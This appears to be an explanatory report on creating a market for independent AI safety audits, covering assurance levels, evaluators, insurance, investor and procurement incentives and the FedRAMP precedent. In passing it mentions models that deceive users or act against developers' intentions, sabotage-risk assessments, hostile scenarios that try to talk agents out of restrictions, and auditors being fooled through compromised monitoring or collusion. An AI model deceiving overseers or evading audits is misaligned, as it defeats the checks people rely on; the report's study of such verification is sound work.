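# Creating a market for independent AI safety verification: building evaluators and finding buyers

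## What independent AI verification is, and why its market is thin

In independent AI verification, people outside the company that built an AI system use evidence to determine whether a specific claim about the system's safety or security is true. AI companies make many such claims, such as that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, that thieves could not easily copy it, or that staff tested it before release and acted on what they found. A carmaker that puts the model into its vehicles has to decide whether to believe these claims, as do the insurer that covers the carmaker and the government department that buys the cars.

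Outsiders usually have only the company's word that an AI model is safe. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models. Developers do publish results, mostly in "system cards", the documents that accompany a new model. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that these cards often omit the methods and sometimes don't name outside testers. Publishing more would only partly help, because some details would be useful to criminals or competitors and others mean little to non-specialists. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by reading confidential records and publishing a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want something comparable for AI.

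### The basic terms

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* is a set of interviews by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checking of AI. In it, Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the testing company Humane Intelligence, described a client in the car industry that wanted an AI system to help drivers navigate but worried that it would distract them. Suppose a software supplier makes this assistant, and it runs on a general-purpose model from a frontier developer, a company that builds such models at or near the limit of current capability.

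An **evaluation** is a test of what a model or system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Here the evaluator might put drivers in a simulator and measure how long they look away from the road while the assistant talks. Chowdhury says no off-the-shelf test covers this, so the evaluator has to design one first.

An **audit** is an independent check of a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. An auditor would ask whether the supplier ran the distraction tests it describes, whether the version it tested is the one in the car, and who had the authority to stop the launch.

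**Certification** is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. A supplier might hold a certificate for how it manages AI risks. **Accreditation** is formal recognition that an auditing or certifying organisation is competent to do its work, so it applies to the body that issued the certificate, not to the supplier. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants accreditation.

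"Assurance" covers everything done to give other people justified confidence in an AI system, including all of the above. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) also separates assurance from audit, and calls for a third party to do it because a company assuring itself has a conflict of interest. Practitioners use the terms more loosely. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that "AI audit" has become so loaded that listeners can hardly know what it refers to. A review of a company's governance and a test for unfair bias are both called AI audits, though they involve almost none of the same activities.

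### Three services that share a name

The confusion matters because discussions of "the AI assurance market" often add together three services with different buyers and different needs.

*Assessment of frontier developers* covers the general-purpose model and the company behind it. Assessors examine whether the model could help someone build a weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether an intruder could steal its weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. There are only a handful of companies to assess, and most of the evidence is confidential.

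*Testing of AI products in use* covers the assistant in the car. The same underlying model could also power a customer-service line or a clinical advice system, and each use can fail in its own ways. Knowledge of driving or medicine therefore matters as much as knowledge of AI. The carmaker can give testers access to the assistant, but not to the model underneath it.

*Certification of management systems* concerns an organisation's procedures. The main standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is international and covers how an organisation manages its AI. When the British government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was still piloting accreditation for the bodies that certify companies against the standard. Such a certificate shows the carmaker that its supplier has an orderly process for dealing with risks, but not whether the assistant distracts drivers.

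Headline figures for the assurance market combine these different services. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's technology department (DSIT), counted 524 British assurance firms. Of these, 225 were themselves AI developers, and the products ranged from training courses to technical testing tools. Growth in that total is therefore little evidence that anyone can audit a frontier developer. Yet the other two services partly depend on such audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on.

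### How much an audit can establish

Audits of the same developer can differ greatly in depth, and a reader who sees only the conclusions cannot tell how deep each audit went. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits of frontier developers by how much confidence their findings can support. At each higher level, auditors get all the access of the level below, plus more.

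| Level | Time and typical access | What could still escape the auditor | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of the model, a view of its written reasoning, safety filters switched on and off, a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
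| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least. Partial view of the model's workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception through compromised monitoring tools or hardware, or through collusion | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
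| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous. Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The largest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements and can offer some assurance about one system for a short time. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence, for instance by repeating a sample of the company's own tests and confirming that the model it examines is the one customers use. AAL-3 adds a serious search for deception. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. The estimated price is roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, all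 with very high uncertainty.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, but at the end of 2025 most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Testing periods rarely exceeded a few weeks and were often only days long. The deepest private arrangements they knew of involved queries to the model, a view of its reasoning, versions without the usual refusals, some unpublished documents, written statements from the company and a single staff interview. They consider one of the first AAL-1 audits to be the evaluator METR's review of a report in which the developer Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. They concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

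AAL-3 and AAL-4 were out of reach because the tools were immature and the institutions were missing. An auditor who wants to rule out deception must show that the company has left out nothing important, and even small acts can have large consequences. An employee can disable a safety feature with a minor change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To catch such acts, an auditor needs a trustworthy account of how the company used all its computing power, and continuous monitoring that does not create a new way for information to leak. One system that lets evaluators and developers work together without exposing their secrets to each other had run only on small models that were not in commercial use. AAL-3 also calls for an oversight body to inspect the auditors and for someone other than the audited company to pay them. The readiness dates for these two levels assumed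 that significant investment would begin soon.

The scale is still a proposal, and its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which carry out assessments of this kind. Nobody yet knows how often two auditors with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues list that among the things worth measuring. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

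### Who does the checking

A few specialist organisations do most of the private evaluation of frontier models. METR, a non-profit, examines whether models might act against their developer's intentions and whether the developer's monitoring would detect it. Apollo Research focuses on deception by AI systems. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, favours methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Philanthropists and the developers themselves provide most of the funding for such organisations.

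Product-testing start-ups such as Humane Intelligence and BABL AI examine AI systems in the setting where a client plans to use them. Among accounting and consulting firms, KPMG and PwC have both announced AI assurance services. The Center for Audit Quality describes such services as covering a company's AI policies, internal controls and regulatory compliance. Government institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models before release and have found problems that developers then fixed. They compete with private evaluators for scarce expertise, but hardly for customers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage led the work on assurance levels, mostly designs standards and runs pilots, and does not intend to become a large auditor.

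### Why buyers buy too little

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* concluded that supply and demand in that market were both below their potential. The barriers it identified include information asymmetries, where one side of a sale knows much more than the other, and positive externalities, where a purchase benefits people who did not pay for it. Both barriers are especially strong for safety checks, and developers' control over access to frontier models makes them worse.

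**Buyers cannot judge the quality of a check.** A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) applies the idea to AI services, where customers can see price and speed but often not reliability or the eventual cost of errors. Checks on AI systems have the same problem. If the carmaker receives a clean report and no accidents follow, it still does not know whether the tests were thorough or it was lucky. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and that a professional profile shows little about whether someone has ever done the work.

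Outside signals of quality are also weak. The UK government called the quality of British assurance services "currently unclear" and noted that none of the existing certifications for competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. Specialists struggle too, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build an evaluation that reliably measures what its designers intend. A buyer who cannot tell careful work from cursory work has little reason to pay extra for it, so a careful evaluator risks losing the contract to a cheaper rival. Some buyers stay away altogether. According to techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, confusion over what is on offer is one of the things holding back demand in that sector.

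**Much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay.** If the carmaker commissions a $1 million audit of the model beneath its assistant, every other company that uses the model benefits, including rival carmakers, so each company would rather have another one pay for it. Pedestrians benefit too. The developer could pay on behalf of all its customers and recover the cost through its prices, but it would still have little commercial reason to look for dangers to people who aren't its customers, such as criminals using the model against them.

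*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats the present uncertainty about AI risk as a market failure with two parts: firms do not measure the costs that AI may impose on them, and the market does not price the harm that AI may do to others. Better information may be enough to make a carmaker buy protection against its own losses, but it will not make the carmaker pay for losses suffered by others.

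Unfamiliarity explains part of the shortfall. In DSIT's research on British industry, which included a survey of 1,347 business leaders, familiarity with risk assessments was 98%, but familiarity with red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, was only 35%. DSIT also found that most users of assurance in Britain were trying to protect their reputations and may not have appreciated its other benefits.

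**Developers control access.** Unlike a car, which anyone can buy and crash-test, a frontier developer's internal records are not for sale, so a customer with money and a competent auditor may still be unable to get a deep audit. The developer decides what an evaluator sees, typically under a confidential contract written for that evaluation. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who hope to see the next model may feel pressure to soften their report on the current one. OpenAI admitted assessors from four organisations in November 2026. Those from Apollo Research could talk freely only with employees OpenAI had approved beforehand, although they could ask to speak to others, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

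Developers have reasonable grounds to be cautious about access. Outsiders with deep access could leak trade secrets or give thieves another way to reach a model's weights, and the UK government found similar worries among ordinary companies that use assurance services. But restricting access also makes it even harder for buyers to judge an evaluation's quality. If the contract is secret, readers of the report may not learn how much the evaluator couldn't see.

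### Where the proposals part

Advocates of a larger market disagree about who should act first. Some look to private buyers, such as enterprises that require audits in their contracts, insurers that charge less for audited systems, and investors who want a report before they commit money. Others would make public agencies the first large customers, because a health service or a defence ministry can refuse to buy unaudited systems. A third group would invest in evaluators before there are customers, because customers can't buy audits until organisations exist to provide them. A fourth group wants a law that requires audits, perhaps carried out by government-designated private bodies known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Sceptics of all these approaches argue that the methods are too immature to sell, or that a private market is the wrong instrument for risks of this kind.

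Some people combine these positions. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wants insurers and corporate buyers to consider audits, and governments to require them for some of their own purchases. When money and expertise are short, people still have to decide what to prioritize, and that choice depends on three disputed questions.

- **What limits the supply of qualified auditors?** If the answer is money, investors and philanthropists can do something about it. If it is access, more money will produce evaluators who wait outside the door.
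- **Do buyers come without a law?** Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), but they did so under an accord with the White House, which makes them an awkward example for either side.
- **Who should pay?** Under the auditee-pays model the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner, which gives the examiner a reason to please it. Insurers, customers, taxpayers or the industry as a whole could pay instead, provided that someone can persuade or oblige them to.

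## The case for private buyers: enterprises, insurers and investors

Miles Brundage thinks commercial pressure could bring AI models under independent scrutiny, much as laboratories test the batteries in vacuum cleaners for fire risk. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Brundage thinks this pressure could come from large businesses that buy the models, insurers, and investors. None of them needs to care about AI safety in general, because each stands to lose money if a system fails. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, as evidence that manufacturers will pay for certification if people avoid products that lack it.

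Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to find out what causes them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built a business on this idea. It certifies and insures AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering customers or writing software with little supervision. Its co-founder Rune Kvist cited historical precedents to Fortune (2025): Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in response to house fires, Underwriters Laboratories grew out of the insurance industry, and car insurers developed crash-test standards.

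AIUC has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells what private buyers would purchase. It has donated to AVERI, and two of its staff co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper, so the leading advocates of private demand are not independent of one another.

### From questionnaire to renewal

The carmaker that wants an AI assistant in its vehicles would typically begin by sending the supplier a questionnaire about which model the assistant runs on, what data it collects and how the supplier tested it. The supplier fills in the form itself, so the carmaker learns only what the supplier claims. A supplier with fifty prospective customers may also face fifty different forms. The audit firm Schellman (2026) lists these custom risk assessments among the causes of slow AI agent purchases. Both sides therefore have a reason to prefer a single outside report.

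The carmaker can require that report in the contract. A useful clause names the tests or the standard, the version of the assistant they apply to, and the date by which the supplier must deliver the results. It lets the carmaker read the full report and requires the supplier to disclose serious incidents and major changes. It also needs a penalty for missing the deadline, such as delayed payment or a right to cancel. A carmaker with a large order can probably get these terms from a small software firm, but that firm has far less power over the frontier developer whose model it uses. The clauses that matter most for frontier models are therefore the ones that very large customers negotiate directly with developers.

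Next, the supplier hires an evaluator and the two agree on what to test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered. A carmaker that plans to launch the assistant with a newer AI model and a connection to the car's controls would learn little from a test of last year's AI model without that connection.

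When the report arrives, the carmaker can demand repairs, restrict what the assistant may do, or decide not to use it. If the carmaker deploys the assistant, the report may later help it in court. Courts have not yet settled what standard of care they will expect from companies deploying AI, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit lets a company show in advance that it acted reasonably.

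The findings go out of date quickly because suppliers keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The carmaker can demand a new test when it renews the contract and ask for interim results between renewals.

If enough customers ask for independent audits when they buy, careful developers gain an advantage. At present, a developer that spends heavily on safety has higher costs than one that only claims to, and customers struggle to tell them apart. An audit lets the careful developer prove the difference and win the contract.

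Some suppliers already expect to benefit from certification. Lovable, whose mostly non-technical customers use AI to build software, obtained a certificate from AIUC in August 2026, though no law required it. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim was to win over the procurement teams that have to approve such tools.

### The AIUC-1 standard

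Lovable is certified as meeting AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025. Its 51 requirements cover six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC puts each agent through about 5,000 hostile scenarios modelled on real failures. Some test whether the agent can be talked out of its restrictions, and others test whether it invents facts or leaks confidential data. AI runs and analyses these tests and people make the final check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. A separate audit firm examines the product's code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), one of the few firms accredited to do so.

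| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the agent to certify | The company that sells it | At the start |
| Run the hostile scenarios | AIUC | Before certification, then every quarter |
| Review code, configuration, logs and documents | An audit firm that the seller picks from those AIUC has accredited | Every year |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC | After the tests and the review |
| Insure the agent | AIUC, through the Lloyd's of London insurance market | Once the agent has its certificate |

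A company with AI governance already in place may be able to finish AIUC-1 certification in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The certificate then allows the company to seek insurance for its AI agents. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, was the first company to put such a policy into effect, in February 2026. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) cites an agent giving a customer incorrect information as an example of a covered risk. Sellers listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry can also display the certificate there for prospective buyers to see.

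Interest in the standard is growing. KPMG obtained a certificate for one of its own agents and names Fin, Harvey and Cursor among the other holders. AIUC raised $40 million in September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). In October the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This is evidence of demand for tests of AI products, but not for audits of the frontier developers whose models those products use.

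Zeltser finds weaknesses in the arrangement. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit. The seller also chooses its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient. AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies, whose income from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. The strength of that reply depends on how AIUC and its backers at Lloyd's would split each loss. Zeltser still considers the certificate useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents.

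### How an audit changes an insurance policy

A company that wants to insure an AI system first has to persuade an insurer to cover it. The insurer asks what the system does, what it can access and who supervises it, and may then ask for tests. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which amount to an audit in practice. The insurer can decline if the results are bad or unavailable.

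Evidence also affects the price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer-service agent could cause a $10 million claim, and the insurer cannot tell whether the annual chance is 1% or 4%. A cautious insurer charges for 4%, or $400,000 before expenses. A $100,000 test would not make the agent safer, but if it convinces the insurer that the true figure is 1%, the charge falls to $100,000 and the customer saves $200,000 after paying for the test.

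An audit may also affect the policy's terms. An insurer can cap its total payout, set a lower cap for one kind of loss, or exclude that loss altogether. A good audit may persuade it to drop an exclusion, and a mixed one may lead it to add a condition, such as requiring a person to approve large payments. The insurer can revisit these terms at renewal.

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to open up two insurance markets, one covering frontier developers themselves and one covering businesses that build on their models. Those businesses would get better terms if an outside auditor had examined the model they use. This could give developers a strong incentive to accept audits, because refusing one might lose them sales.

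Insurers also have their own reason to look closely at the models. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, as aicentral reported in *The coverage gap*. They worry more about a fault in one widely used model that triggers thousands of claims at once. That danger may lead an insurer to want to know more about the model, or to refuse to cover AI at all.

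### What insurers exclude in late 2026

Many have begun to prepare for refusal. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which cover ordinary claims from outsiders:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
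- CG 40 48 removes only the last of these.
- CG 35 08 removes injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

Some insurers have gone further on their own. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. AIG sought permission to use exclusions but told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use them.

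As of October 2026, Verisk was considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents. That month Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excluded it.

Most AI cover, however, still arises by accident, from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this cover "silent", and Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category. National Law Review gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents a detail during a medical consultation. If the doctor misses the error and the patient dies, an ordinary malpractice policy should cover the claim. Coverage is less certain if the invented detail goes straight into a prescription without a doctor reviewing it. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) advised policyholders that many AI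 losses still fall under traditional insurance.

Silent cover weakens demand for audits, because a company that is already covered has little reason to pay for a test to get insurance. Blanket exclusions on their own don't create demand either, since an insurer that covers no AI losses doesn't need to know how likely they are. Insurers create demand when they exclude AI losses from ordinary policies and sell separate cover for them to companies that pass a test. AIUC does this, but such policies remain small. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, while specialist insurers estimate that the largest AI companies are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said those companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

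Even a small policy can be useful to a developer, because it shows regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk and staked money on its assessment. But insurance can also discourage candour. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances use a safety problem reported inside a company as grounds to deny its executives liability cover. He meant this as a way to help enforce voluntary commitments, but executives who fear losing cover may also prefer that safety problems go unrecorded.

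### What investors can ask for

Before putting money into a company, investors carry out due diligence, which means checking whether the business is what its managers say it is. They read contracts and accounts, question staff, and hire specialists. An investor in a frontier developer could add an audit to its due diligence. If the auditor found that thieves could easily copy the developer's main model, the investor could offer less, make payment conditional on fixing the weakness, or withdraw. It could also require repeat audits for as long as it held its shares. A large investor can ask for confidential records that the developer would never show an ordinary customer.

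Going public also gives AI developers a legal reason to buy audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list their shares. Kahn writes that a listed developer that had hired no auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the US securities regulator if a safety failure contributed to a fall in its share price. Paying for an audit beforehand could be an inexpensive way to reduce that risk.

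However, Brundage spoke about what investors may do, and gave no example of one that had refused to invest without an audit. Competition for a stake in a leading AI company can also make investors less thorough, because a founder with several offers can choose the investor who asks the fewest questions.

### Splitting the bill

Even if all these buyers want audits, each would prefer that another paid. Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit of a model costs $500,000 and is worth $20,000 to each of the 100 companies that use the model, because they suffer fewer failures and spend less on their own checks. A company that bought the audit alone would lose $480,000, so none does, even though the audit would be worth $2 million to them all together. Twenty-five companies paying $20,000 each would cover the cost.

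They could commission a shared report. If 40 companies join, each pays $12,500 and has a net gain of $7,500. The organiser has to stop companies from waiting for others to pay and then reading the report for free. It could collect pledges that take effect only when 40 companies have signed, and show the report only to members. This excludes the other 60 companies, although letting them read it would cost almost nothing.

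The developer can solve the problem more simply, because it already has a contract with all 100 customers. It commissions the audit, gives everyone the report and raises each customer's price by $5,000, which leaves each customer $15,000 better off. Even without a price rise, the developer recovers the cost of the audit if the report attracts ten new customers who each bring in $50,000 of profit. Sellers of AI agents make the same calculation when they seek an AIUC-1 certificate. The drawback of this arrangement is that the developer chooses its own auditor.

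An insurer could also pay for the audit. If it covers 50 of the 100 companies, and the audit would reduce expected claims by $20,000 at each, the insurer would spend $500,000 to save $1 million. It doesn't need to persuade its policyholders to cooperate, but it does need the developer to give the auditor access.

### Capable customers test for themselves

In *Why eval startups fail*, Liao (2025) doubts that there are many customers to share the cost. Liao had watched start-ups try to sell evaluations in each wave of generative AI and had seen none succeed outside the niche of safety evaluations. These start-ups need customers who are technical enough to build products on AI models but can't test the models themselves. Liao thinks almost nobody fits that description, because developers who understand what a ten-point gain on a mathematics test means can usually run the test, while the rest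 want a working product and have no use for a table of scores.

This is a strong objection to selling model comparisons to software developers. It is weaker against audits. An insurer has reason to distrust a customer's account of its own risks, so the carmaker's own tests cannot satisfy its insurer. The carmaker's engineers also cannot inspect the frontier developer's security or interview its staff. AIUC also sells to a different audience, mainly the security and purchasing departments that can block a deal. Liao concedes that market-research firms sell simplified ratings to executives choosing between large contracts.

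But if the most capable customers test for themselves, the remaining buyers are the ones least able to tell a careful report from a superficial one, and they may be satisfied with a badge rather than a rigorous audit. Liao also warns that AI companies tune their models to well-known tests, so scores rise faster than real quality. A certificate based on familiar scenarios could mislead buyers in the same way unless the evaluator keeps changing the scenarios.

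Capable customers could help prevent this by helping to set the standard. AIUC has a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large American companies that helps shape AIUC-1. Its members know a good deal about the dangers to their own businesses, but their work deals much less with dangers to others.

### Whose risks private money covers

Companies that buy AI products mostly worry about products that don't work. Kvist named invented facts, unauthorised actions, data leaks and security weaknesses as the risks that keep enterprises from using agents widely. AIUC-1 has the same emphasis. Stan describes quarterly outside testing behind every requirement, but according to CompliancePoint's summary, the controls against catastrophic misuse require companies to "implement or document" safeguards. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society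 areas. A certificate could therefore be backed by thousands of tests of how an agent treats its users, but little more than paperwork on whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

Better cost-sharing would not fix this. Suppose the invented example included a second audit, which costs $1 million and looks for ways criminals could use the model against third parties. It is worth $10 million to the public but only $2,000 to each of the 100 customers, who together would pay at most $200,000, a fifth of the cost.

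Insurers and investors bring more money, but their losses are capped. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same whether an accident costs $50 million or $50 billion, and a shareholder can lose only the value of its shares. Both have good reason to pay for audits that reveal likely, medium-sized losses, but little financial reason to investigate how much worse an accident could become.

Private demand could still reduce some catastrophic risks as a side effect. Testing whether a hostile user can talk an agent out of its restrictions helps guard against both petty fraud and serious cybercrime. An enterprise that demands better protection for its data may push a developer to improve defences that also guard the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues add that one notorious accident can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island set back nuclear power, which gives every AI investor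 some stake in the safety of rivals to the companies they back.

The overlap is smallest for dangers that arise inside the developer before it has anything to sell. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, since these can cause harm without being released. A carmaker has no contract for such a model, so it can't require a check through one.

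## The case for public agencies as the first large customers

The second hypothetical audit above looks for ways criminals could use a model against third parties, and private customers would cover only a fifth of its cost. A government has a financial reason to pay the rest. After a serious attack, it funds the police investigation, hospital care and repairs, whoever the victim was, while private buyers can ignore these dangers.

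Public agencies also have bargaining power because they buy at scale. A carmaker cannot dictate terms to the frontier developer whose model powers its assistant, but a government department that buys thousands of cars can refuse any car with an unaudited assistant, and a defence ministry can deal with the developer directly. Because every bidder for a public tender has to meet the same published conditions, evaluators don't have to design a new audit for each client. Suppliers also take a bigger risk if they lie to a public agency. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform, ProPublica reported. She has pleaded not guilty.

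Governments also need evaluations of models they will never buy. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that Chinese developers will not volunteer their models for American testing, but that the US government should still be able to evaluate a new one within days. A carmaker that uses an American model has no reason to pay for such an evaluation. Scale sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation.

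### Buying tests, or making suppliers bring them

A government that wants to start the market can buy evaluations itself, or it can require its AI suppliers to provide an independent audit. It can also make an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a fixed number of audits at a fixed price from any evaluator that meets a set standard.

When an agency buys an evaluation directly, it chooses the question and the evaluator. The developer still has to give the evaluator access, but it cannot reward a flattering report with another contract.

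In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, selected Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the two would write the criteria together, covering areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could volunteer a model for a single round of testing and choose whether to share the results with safety institutes around the world. FedScoop reported no payment from the institute, so the agreement is better evidence that a government can give an evaluator official standing than that it will pay for one. Scale's independence was also a problem, because its main business was supplying training data for AI, and in June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company.

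Other public bodies have offered money. The US Defense Department gave Scale a one-year contract in 2024 to work out how to test large language models. In 2025 the European Commission opened a tender of about €9 million for technical help to its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under EU law. The tender divided the work by type of danger, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. That sum would pay for at most about ten AAL-2 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated.

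An agency with such a budget has to decide which tests to build itself and which to buy. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests criteria for this choice, including how rare the expertise is, whether the work needs classified information or deep access to a model, how urgent the danger is, and whether the agency could tell if the finished test did not work.

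Thurnherr and colleagues apply these criteria to biological weapons. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced weapon may draw on classified material and needs deep access, so they would have a government institute develop it in-house. A study of how much a model helps people who have only unclassified information needs specialist knowledge but little access. For that, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps require AI companies to develop tests too. An institute can also split the work with a contractor, who supplies the specialist skill while the institute handles anything classified. They point out that in-house development does nothing to encourage outside evaluators.

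Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that, besides paying fees, a public agency could negotiate access to models for an evaluator, which would make the evaluator less dependent on the developer's goodwill. The agency could also accept legal liability for evaluators during the first few years, when nobody knows what claims they may face.

A procurement requirement costs the agency less, because the supplier hires the auditor and spreads the cost over all its customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend such requirements for frontier AI, with especially strong ones for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. The agency would state the assurance level, the risks the audit must cover and the accreditation the auditor must hold. A health ministry might, for example, reject any clinical advice system unless an accredited auditor had completed an AAL-2 audit of the model's developer in the past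 six months. Because this condition applies to the whole company, it could cover models that the developer uses only internally, which the carmaker has no way to cover. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks.

Actual purchasing rules require much less. In late 2024 the British government planned to add AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire that suppliers fill in about themselves, to its procurement policy in the medium term, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*. In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI directed agencies to write data rights and continuing performance checks into their contracts, but did not make an outside audit a condition of sale. In Singapore's 2025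 assurance pilot, the government acted more as a broker than as a customer, pairing specialist testers with companies already using generative AI.

American agencies have also been getting AI for almost nothing. In 2025 the government announced deals that gave them OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, according to ProPublica. Those prices won't cover a $1 million audit, but the developers want the paid business that may follow. An agency can therefore demand an audit before its staff come to depend on the product, when it has more leverage than it will afterwards. ProPublica found that federal customers who accepted a free security upgrade from Microsoft were effectively locked in, because moving to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly.

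### FedRAMP, the closest precedent

The US government has already used a purchasing rule to create an audit industry. In 2011 it set up FedRAMP to check the security of cloud services, the computing power and software that agencies rent over the internet. Before then, each agency had vetted these services itself. The White House budget office told agencies to use services that had passed a common review, so a provider that passed once could sell to all of them.

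On the most common route, a provider finds an agency to sponsor it and hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service against federal security requirements and writes a report. The agency reviews the report, settles any problems with the provider and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP then checks the file and lists the service for other agencies. The provider pays the assessor, which FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* justifies as saving taxpayers money.

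Assessors appeared quickly. In May 2012, a month before the programme began operating, the government published a list of nine, eight of them private, as Nextgov's *GSA unveils list of FedRAMP third-party assessment organizations* (2012) reported. Firms could prepare before the first customer arrived because the government had published the requirements and agencies had to use the programme. The assessors' market later spread beyond the original buyer to GovRAMP, a similar programme for other public bodies such as states, which relies on assessors accredited by the same organisation as FedRAMP's. By November 2026 FedRAMP listed 557 certified services.

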